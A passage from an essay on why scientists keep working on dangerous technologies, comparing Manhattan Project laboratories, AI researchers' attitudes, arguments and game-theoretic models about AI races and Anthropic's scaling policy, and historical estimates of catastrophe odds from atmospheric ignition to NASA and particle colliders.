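The difference between the two laboratories suggests that people question dangerous work when they have time to think. Events after the war support this. Once the bombs were finished, scientists at Los Alamos founded an association to discuss atomic policy, and its weekly meetings usually drew more than 500 people, compared with about 20 at Wilson's. Many of the same scientists were still working at the same laboratory, so a difference in personality can't easily explain the change. But by then the bomb had also destroyed two cities, and the whole world knew about it. Either fact could explain the higher attendance.

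Wilson's meeting is harder to explain by lack of time. Even during the rush, the attendees stopped to consider whether to go on, and they decided to do so. A heavy workload may explain why so few people attended, but not why those who came chose to continue.

Oppenheimer's leadership better explains the conclusion. Wilson told the Nuclear Museum's interviewer that he always felt "about a foot taller" in Oppenheimer's presence. Thorpe and Shapin collected many such descriptions and argue that his charisma mattered because nobody was sure what kind of place Los Alamos was. It was part army base, part university and part factory, and scientists looked to him to show them how to behave. While his deputies enforced the schedules, he kept his reputation for openness and friendly persuasion. When Szilard sent his petition to the physicist Edward Teller at Los Alamos, Teller took it to Oppenheimer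 before asking anyone to sign, and then declined to circulate it.

Compton favoured using the bomb as much as Oppenheimer did, and they served on the same panel, so the directors' opinions alone cannot explain the difference between their laboratories. Dissent still grew under Compton, who forwarded his critics' report and had their colleagues polled. Oppenheimer's persuasiveness seems to have mattered more, as he could convince worried people that finishing the bomb would serve the cause they were worried about.

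He also led people who felt they were taking part in something great. One resident recalled "having the time of our lives", and a physicist said he had found the spirit of Athens and "an ideal republic" at Los Alamos. These memories are the clearest sign of a heroic story among the laboratory's staff, and the feeling they describe may have made leaving seem like exile. But most of them date from after the war, when the project had succeeded and its scientists were famous. The laboratory had forbidden personal journals, so historians have few accounts from the time to compare them with. Thorpe and Shapin nevertheless think the memories broadly reflect what people felt at the time.

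Secrecy explains less than one might expect about why scientists kept working. Los Alamos was fenced and isolated, but its scientists talked to each other more freely than people elsewhere in the project did. All staff with science degrees could attend a weekly colloquium on the whole technical programme. At Chicago, security rules kept junior scientists from learning that Franck and Szilard shared their worries. If secrecy inside a laboratory suppressed dissent, Chicago should have had less dissent than Los Alamos, but it had more. Isolation from other laboratories may have mattered more, though it was not complete. Wilson travelled to Chicago about once a month as a courier and carried political talk both ways, but he never heard that the Chicago group had made a formal proposal to the government.

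The openness at Los Alamos may even have strengthened people's commitment. Groves, who disliked the colloquium, later agreed that it existed mainly to maintain morale and "a feeling of common purpose". A scientist who understands how his part fits into the whole may find it harder to abandon the work. An AI company should therefore not assume that sharing its research freely among its staff will lead to more objections.

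It also seems unlikely that Chicago's scientists were simply more political than those at Los Alamos. Byers considers whether the disagreement was between Europeans, who distrusted governments, and more trusting Americans, but points out that many Americans agreed with Franck. Los Alamos had plenty of Europeans too, including Niels Bohr, who talked so much about the bomb's effect on the post-war world that Wilson called him "almost the conscience of the project".

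The comparison also doesn't show whether scientists kept going because they were too busy to have doubts or too interested in the work. Chicago's scientists had more free time and no great unsolved problem left to absorb them, and two laboratories are too few to tell which difference mattered. AI companies could learn more by asking the same researchers whether the project should continue, first in the last weeks before a model's release and again a month after it. If workload matters more, doubts should rise after the release. If interest matters more, they should rise only among researchers who have not yet started on an interesting new problem. Many would have started already, because companies begin work on the next model before they release the current one.

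### Interviews with AI and biotechnology researchers

Some scientists avoid questions about the consequences of their work even when they have no deadline. Wilson, in *Co-operation or Chaos?*, admitted that before the war he could well have said that nuclear physics had no immediate social function. Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams found a similar attitude when they interviewed 15 researchers about global catastrophic risks, dangers that could kill people and damage civilisation worldwide.

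For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) started with their own and their colleagues' contacts, asked those people to suggest others, and then looked for interviewees to fill gaps in seniority, field, location and gender. They did not aim for a representative sample. About half the interviewees worked on AI and half on biotechnology, and four-fifths worked in the United States. More than a third were at the top of their field. Each interview lasted 30 to 80 minutes, and the researchers sorted the responses into themes that they revised as they went.

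The most striking theme was what Nathan and Hyams call the "engineering mindset", an overriding wish to understand things and make them work. One AI researcher was happiest when "just focusing on understanding and building stuff". Another, a senior figure, would have preferred not to think about policy at all because he found it "boring and distressing". Such researchers' curiosity about the technical problem crowds out their interest in how society should govern the technology, and they treat that interest as a matter of taste. Nathan and Hyams do not think these researchers deny that the wider effects of their work matter.

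One interviewee made a stronger claim, similar to Rotblat's, that the "joy and pleasure of discovery" is so powerful that scientists will find some reason to continue any line of research regardless of the dangers. If he is right, refuting a researcher's reason for continuing will achieve little, because the researcher will find another, as happened at Los Alamos when arguments about the United Nations replaced arguments about Germany. But he was describing his colleagues, and the interviews contain no case of a researcher replacing one reason with another.

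The engineering mindset can keep researchers working without changing their risk estimate or risk tolerance. A researcher may think a project has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and believe that 1% is the most anyone should accept, without ever comparing the two numbers. Carlsmith, by contrast, has thought about the odds at length and works at Anthropic anyway. A warning with better evidence would not do much for a researcher who has stopped asking whether the risk is acceptable, but a regular meeting where everyone had to answer that question might help.

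The interviewees also said little about the people they might put at risk. They used "self-government" to mean government by scientists, and only one, who worked for the European Commission, brought up a role for everyone else affected. One researcher, when asked whether the people subject to a technology might govern it, was in favour but struggled to imagine how that could happen. A senior microbiologist said that scientists are sensitive to everyone's concerns because a catastrophe would affect scientists too. That gives scientists a reason to be careful, but it doesn't mean other people have consented to the risk.

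Many interviewees described most scientists as uninterested in governance but did not see themselves that way, and they discussed specific policies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, in lively detail. Nathan and Hyams call this "exceptionalism". These interviewees often had more to say about a neighbouring field, where they had little influence, than about their own, where they could have changed the direction of research at an early stage.

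Exceptionalism has two possible explanations, and Nathan and Hyams caution against settling on either without more research. Their interviewees may really have been unusual, since people who care about policy are more likely to agree to an interview about it. Or scientists may care more than they admit to one another, so each wrongly feels alone. Nathan and Hyams submitted the paper in January 2021, so their interviews predate ChatGPT, which made the risks of AI a common topic of conversation. Researchers today may find the subject harder to avoid, but may still find it just as easy to leave to somebody else.

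If the second explanation is right, many people inside an AI company could have serious doubts while each assumes the others have none. A secret ballot like Daniels's would be an easy way to find out, provided it included the option to stop, which his did not.

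## The argument that someone worse will build it first

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which Altman sent about seven months before OpenAI was founded.

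Researchers still reason this way, including colleagues whom Jacob Coxon criticised for it when he resigned, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports. The argument has three premises:

1. Somebody will build the technology in any case.
2. It matters who builds it, because some builders would be more careful than others.
3. A person who joins the more careful builder helps it to get there first.

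If all three are true, joining makes catastrophe less likely, so d is negative in the bookkeeping rule, r + b > d × L. With L at 1,000 and d at −0.1%, the right-hand side is −1, so even a researcher who gets nothing from the job and mildly dislikes it (r + b = −0.5) should carry on. Taking part becomes a duty because staying away endangers other people, even though the researcher's tolerance for risk hasn't changed.

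The replaceability argument, that abstaining changes nothing, is weaker than the argument that someone worse will build the technology first. It permits people to join but doesn't require them to, and an engineer at the most careless company can use it as well as an engineer at the most careful one.

The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. A researcher who joins the careful company does nothing to help it win if an equally good engineer would have taken her place. People often blur the two, as in the reasoning Jasmine Sun described to 80,000 Hours: "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." "They" could be other applicants for the same job or a rival company. Some researchers can't easily claim to be replaceable. According to Sun, companies offer them pay packages of $100 million because so few people have their influence.

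### A worked example

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 8% if a careful company leads the field and 12% if its rival does, and the two are equally likely to lead. The total risk is 10%. If a researcher joins the careful company and raises its chance of leading to 51%, the total risk falls to 0.51 × 8% + 0.49 × 12%, or 9.96%.

But her work may also speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety. If that raises the danger by 0.1 percentage points no matter who leads, the total danger is 0.51 × 8.1% + 0.49 × 12.1%, or 10.06%, and her joining has made the world slightly more dangerous.

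Her effect on the risk is the extra danger from speed, minus the shift in the odds multiplied by the difference in risk between the two companies. Here the shift is one percentage point and the difference is four, so joining helps only if the extra danger from speed is below 0.04 points. Nobody has measured that danger. One employee among thousands would probably shift the odds by less than a point, but she would also speed up the race less, so scaling both down doesn't settle whether joining helps.

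The effect on total risk depends on the kind of work she does. If she does safety research that cuts the careful company's own risk from 8% to 7.9%, and she doesn't speed up the race, the total falls to 9.91%. An engineer who makes models more capable brings no such reduction to offset the risk added by speeding up the race.

The argument also works only if somebody is almost certain to build the technology anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments agree to a halt that removes the danger, so that the total risk starts at 9%. If one more strong competitor lowers the chance of a halt to 9%, joining raises the total risk to 9.06%, even with no extra danger from speed. People who call AGI inevitable leave out the possibility of a halt, and in surveys they also tend to want faster progress.

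The example also shows how warnings can persuade a guardian to join. If the danger is five times as great, at 40% and 60%, the same one-point shift cuts the total risk by 0.2 points instead of 0.04, so joining does five times as much good. She should change her mind if she finds evidence that her company is no more careful than its rival, that her work speeds up the race, or that the rival isn't racing.

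### A model of the race

The example holds each company's danger fixed, but competition may change how careful the companies are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this could happen. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

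A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility to the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows any capabilities, including its own, all choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, becomes more likely to win by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. It also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

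s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two fully hostile teams and μ at 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for other cases, all with μ at 1.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
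| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility increase the danger in every column. Information increases it too, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When everyone knows everything, the leader only has to move fast enough to stay ahead of the second team, so its safety level equals its lead divided by e. A fully hostile leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1.

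Adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it when capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 6, hostility at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The result about information depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled races between two states in which luck sometimes decides the winner. They found that races are usually safer when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. The exception is when a small lead almost guarantees victory. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a state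 that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided it is not very capable or hostility is only moderate.

Each team in these models takes exactly the precautions that serve its aims, without being reckless or swayed by a story, and the result can still be a very high chance of disaster. That supports the rival explanation that researchers who accept great danger are reasoning correctly about a race. But e measures how bad a team thinks it would be for someone else to win, so a story that makes rivals look worse raises e and makes every team less careful.

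Using the argument to found a new company is riskier than using it to join an existing one. In the 2013 model, with μ and e at 1 and no information, the chance of disaster is zero with one team, 50% with two, 67% with three and 75% with four. Altman wanted a competitor to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders. Each new company may have been more careful than the last, a possibility the model excludes because its teams differ only in capability. But a newcomer also puts pressure on the companies already racing, which the worked example leaves out.

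### The race against Germany

The physicists who joined the Manhattan Project to beat Germany had good reason to fear that they were behind, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in late 1938. At Leo Szilard's urging, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941.

By June 1942 Germany had decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, according to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022). German physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other weapons needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. German research continued on a small scale, but the Americans were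 no longer racing anyone when the Army took charge of their project that summer.

They didn't know this until much later. General Groves sent an intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out what the Germans had achieved. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission's scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read papers left behind by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. He concluded that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb. In April 1945 the mission found the last German experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which the reactor in Chicago had done in December 1942.

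Rotblat resigned after a British colleague told him in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German programme to deter. According to Daniel Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told others why he was leaving, in case they resigned too. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein as saying in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail.

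One reader of Belfield's essay objected that this is hindsight, because even a modest chance that Hitler would be the only leader with atomic bombs was a strong reason to build one. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew.

The Manhattan Project also helped to create the next rival. Belfield attributes the Soviet Union's first bomb, tested four years after the war, to Soviet spies in the project. He suggests that without the American effort, nuclear weapons might have arrived a decade or so later, possibly after Stalin's death. This is speculation, but it illustrates how speed can add danger, as in the worked example.

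### Ellsberg and the missile gap

Ellsberg is famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. In the late 1950s he was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the satellite Sputnik, before the United States had a working equivalent of either. American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. RAND's analysts feared that a surprise attack could then destroy most American bombers on the ground.

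Ellsberg's memories of RAND, which Belfield quotes at length, are one of the clearest examples of a mission story among experts on a deadly technology. His colleagues felt they were "in the most literal sense working to save the world". He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer. He and another young analyst turned down the generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to use it. When a former adviser accused him of selling out for a high salary, he replied that he would gladly work there without pay.

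In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet Union's total at four of these missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Ellsberg realised that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. He also concluded that the Soviet government had passed up its only chance to build a force that could disarm America, so it probably wasn't planning to conquer the world as Hitler had. Belfield notes that the United States didn't slow its own missile programme in response.

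Ellsberg came to blame his security clearances. Access to secret estimates had made the analysts feel they knew more than the public, and the secrecy had kept critics from checking the figures. AI researchers at a secretive company may be in a similar position, since they hear about rivals mainly from colleagues who share their fears.

These cases don't prove that people usually overestimate their rivals. Another reader pointed out that Belfield had chosen two cases that fit his warning, and Belfield replied that he had meant to tell cautionary tales, not to survey the record. Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals. In the 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of long-range bombers, but it built only 93 of the type the Americans feared. The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history partly because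 it assumed that the United States was cheating on the 1972 treaty against such weapons. But the Americans also underestimated the Soviet Union when they thought it would need a decade to make an atomic bomb.

Accurate information would have made people safer in 1942 and 1958, when the most useful fact was that the other side had not started racing. It adds to the danger in Armstrong and his co-authors' model, where every team is already racing.

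### The case for not stopping alone

Anthropic makes this argument officially in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Earlier versions committed the company to keep the danger from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did, but the February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies could no longer do useful safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

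Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gives a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that stopped alone during such a period would seem to be raising a false alarm and would have used up its credibility.

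Karnofsky also thinks rigid promises can backfire. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives one reason they might, which is that a company required to pause at a certain level of capability has an incentive not to admit it has reached that level. Still, he says a lone pause might one day be the best way to raise the alarm, depending on the evidence and the politics.

This view is attractive in the worked example, where the total risk rises from 10% to 12% if the careful company stops, because its rival then leads for certain. But this assumes that the rival's risk stays at 12%. If the rival took more care with nobody close behind it, and its risk fell below 10%, stopping would help. How likely this is depends on how many competitors remain. In the 2013 model with fully hostile teams, μ at 1 and no information, going from two teams to one removes the danger, while going from five to four only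 cuts it from 80% to 75%. Karnofsky's position is therefore easier to defend with several frontier AI companies in the race than it would be with two.

In a 2023 outline that Karnofsky quotes, the evaluation group METR said that a developer that continued because of its rivals should tell its staff, board and governments that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky says he would now tone down that language. Without such a statement, though, outsiders can't tell whether a company is continuing reluctantly or would have continued anyway.

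Moving faster could itself be safer. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discuss whether the greatest danger comes from the race or from the uncertain period before anyone has AGI, when states may misjudge one another. If that period is more dangerous, getting through it quickly could reduce the risk, in which case the speed term in the worked example would change sign.

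### Objections to racing

Critics object both to an AI race and to talk of one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that a real race tempts developers to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely, and that talk of a race is risky even if no race exists yet. They asked how researchers could describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation instead. Eight years later, according to Transformer, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the idea of a race between America and China for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

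*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind an American crash programme are reasons not to start one. Supporters of such a programme assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But a state that expects its enemy to gain such an advantage has a strong reason to attack first, and that reason grows with the size of the advantage. A hurried programme is also more likely to lose control of what it builds.

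They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both sides at 2 and holding back alone at 1. Each should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 5, each should race whatever the other does. So anyone who thinks that a sole winner would probably lose control of its AI has reason to see a trust dilemma, in which inspections and treaties could work. An essay in Time similarly argues that one side can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of this one may be the AI itself.

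*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) questions whether a careful builder can stay ahead. It argues that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader's progress helps its rivals advance too. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it with its R1 model four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers.

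If Arbel and Tokson are right, a researcher who joins the careful company has little effect on who leads and more on how fast everyone moves. That combination made joining harmful in the worked example. They accept that some leads last. Makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chip-making machines have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage lies in factories and practical skill. An AI that could improve itself might also extend a lead faster than rivals could copy it. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect chips and electricity to limit such growth, but the possibility is the best reason to think finishing first would matter.

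### How close the rivals are

Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026 that AI companies were changing places on public leaderboards every month. The American companies, then, are clearly in a race, and their leads are short. This weakens the claim that a careful leader makes the world safer, because a company that is a month ahead can't spend half a year on extra safety work without falling behind.

Whether China is racing towards AGI is much less clear. Transformer reports that the country's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI, and that its five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop it. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a national sprint would require. The developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Wire China also finds that the country does not appear to be racing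 towards AGI. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build it.

Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher quoted by Transformer, says that achieving AGI is "a heroic narrative" in the United States but that he finds little of this in Chinese discussion. Americans may therefore be attributing their own ambitions to a rival that mostly wants useful products. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

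A country can stay close behind the leaders in AI without an all-out effort. The four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 suggest that Chinese developers can be only months behind, even on far smaller budgets. If these developers depend mainly on copying, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the claim that somebody else would build AGI just as soon is wrong. The claim is closer to right if they can now make the main discoveries themselves.

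Public comparisons can't settle this because they cover only released models, and companies keep stronger ones to themselves. Belfield suggests other signs that a rival has started to sprint, such as leading scientists who suddenly stop publishing, large new concentrations of computing power and a jump in state spending. A researcher who takes a dangerous job because of a rival has a reason to look for those signs before she starts and afterwards.

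## Odds of catastrophe: how they were estimated and who accepted them

The worked example of a race used invented percentages, but scientists have sometimes had to estimate the odds of a disaster that their own work might cause. The cases differ in how people estimated the odds, whether anyone had set a limit on acceptable odds beforehand, who decided whether to proceed, and who would have died if that decision had been wrong.

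### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists in Berkeley to discuss how to design an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. He asked whether the same heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, starting a reaction that might spread through the whole atmosphere. The hydrogen in seawater might fuse in the same way.

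Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, did a first calculation. In a 1991 interview printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and thought that Teller had quickly accepted this. Meanwhile, Oppenheimer had taken a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the possibility. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that they needed further experiments to confirm that the air was safe. Nobody had made the necessary measurements before the Trinity test in July 1945.

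A reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. In August 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a secret report, LA-602. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments heat the surrounding electrons, which give off X-rays. The atmosphere is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating more air. Where the three men were uncertain, they chose the assumption that made ignition easiest, for instance that any two nitrogen nuclei that met would react. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

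The physicists called the ratio of energy losses to gains the safety factor. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reprints, notes that it falls to about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature, which is thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun and far beyond what any bomb then under consideration could reach. A safety factor of 1.6 means that fusion would have had to release 60% more energy than the physicists assumed to match the losses, and they had assumed the worst. It does not measure the probability that they had missed something. They ended by calling for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

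They also finished the report 13 months after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier, unpublished report in 1943. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, when they were extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was then defending the safety of the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to exaggerate the difference.

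Later work confirmed that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse and found fusion less likely than Teller's group had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the figures. In the 1970s scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require seawater with about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has, and a bomb hundreds of thousands of times larger than any ever built.

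The only risk threshold anyone has attached to the story is doubtful. In a 1959 Sunday magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. In her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth were more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe later answered that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Compton's words in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost exactly, and questions how much of the interview took place. Horgan's retelling gives the number as one in three million instead.

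If Compton did set that limit, it was less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all works out to about 7,000 expected deaths. The limit is also hard to reconcile with his remark that accepting "the slavery of the Nazis" would be better than risking the end of mankind, which suggests a limit close to zero.

Bethe had been less absolute soon after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". He may have become surer as the measurements came in, or grown tired of the question, as Wellerstein suspects.

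A small group of physicists decided that the answer was good enough. In *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg found no evidence that they ever raised the matter with civilian leaders. Hitler, by contrast, did hear of a similar fear. Albert Speer recalled that he was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star, but Germany gave up on a crash programme for practical reasons.

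Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives the physicists credit for checking at all, but objects that secrecy prevented any outside review and that they badly wanted the bomb to be safe to test. He thinks they could at least have asked a second team to analyse the problem independently, and a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead.

He also points to a calculation that American weapons scientists got wrong. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons, but the bomb exploded with three times that force because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and knew more about fusion by then. Bethe's group was right about the atmosphere, but Castle Bravo makes it hard to believe that the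 group's chance of a serious error was below 1%.

Almost nobody knew about the risk, although everyone on Earth was exposed to it. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, raised this problem in 1946, when he worried that an underwater nuclear test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He was more afraid that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had taken even a tiny risk of this kind on weak evidence.

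### NASA's use and avoidance of numbers

Apollo's planners set thresholds in advance, a 90% chance that a mission would succeed and a 99.9% chance that its crew would come home. Such goals look unattainable for a complicated machine. A spacecraft with 1,000 parts, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed only 37% of the time if any single failure ended the mission.

NASA asked General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely, and the company put it below 5%. According to Trudy Bell and Karl Esch's 1989 account in *IEEE Spectrum*, NASA's administrator thought the numbers could do "irreparable harm" if they became public, and stopped the work. NASA's engineers instead listed the ways each part could fail, added backups where they could, and tested the equipment heavily.

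This was partly public relations, but the engineers also had good reason to distrust the figure. Apollo crews attempted seven landings and made six. If each attempt had had a 5% chance, the odds of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million. The estimate may have been fair for the equipment at the time General Electric made it, because the engineers kept improving the designs afterward.

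When NASA decided in 1968 to send Apollo 8 around the Moon, the people involved relied on personal estimates of the odds. No crew had yet flown on the Saturn V rocket, and two of its engines had shut down early on its previous flight. Susan Borman, the commander's wife, asked Chris Kraft, the director of flight operations, for an honest estimate of her husband's chances, and he said fifty-fifty. Bill Anders, one of the crew, privately put the chances at one third for success, one third for a failure they would survive, and one third for not coming back. Jerome Lederer, NASA's safety director, pointed out that the vehicle had 5.6 million parts, so even 99.9% reliability would leave 5,600 defects.

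Taken literally, Kraft's and Anders's odds were hundreds of times worse than the official goal for crew safety. Lambright's *Case Studies in NASA High-Technology Risk Assessment and Management* treats Apollo 8 as one of three critical decisions in which the agency's managers had to assess risk. The managers chose the mission, the three astronauts accepted it, and nobody outside the spacecraft was in much danger.

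Estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, according to Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of Challenger and its crew of seven. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the very low ones. Feynman calculated that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

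Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight. The managers' estimate implied a 0.025% chance of losing a Shuttle by then, while the engineers' implied 22%. NASA ultimately lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. The engineers were much closer, but they may also have been too optimistic, since NASA analysts looked back at the first nine flights in 2011 and put the risk on each at about 1 in 9.

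A safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials responded by treating the importance of the mission as evidence that it would work. They said that those rockets had carried no crew, and that because the Shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

In his memoir, Feynman describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight. The engineers answered around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it, and gave 1 in 100,000 only when Feynman pressed him. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes Feynman's conclusion that management exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". Feynman did not know whether managers wanted to protect their funding or believed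 their figure.

NASA later made it policy to use both qualitative and quantitative risk assessment. NASA says the quantitative method suits unlikely but severe events with few statistics, a description that would have fitted a Moon landing in the 1960s.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in a new collider. Some members of the public feared the collisions would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the ordinary kinds. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb nearby nuclei and keep growing until it had converted the whole planet.

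The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger. They gave theoretical reasons to think that a collider could not make such an object, and they noted that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions with at least as much energy. But a strangelet from a cosmic-ray collision would move through the Moon at high speed and might break up on the way, whereas one from two beams that meet head-on could be almost at rest.

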